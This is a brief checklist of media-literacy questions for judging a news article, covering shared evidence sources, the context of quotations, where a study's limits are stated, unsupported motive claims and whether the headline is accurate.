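- Do several pieces of supporting evidence go back to the same experiment or announcement?
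- What did the original document say immediately before and after the quoted words?
- Does the article give the study's own limits, and do they appear near the claim or only at the end?
- If the article accuses someone of a motive, does it offer any evidence besides the fact that they benefited?
- Would the headline still be accurate for someone who read nothing else?
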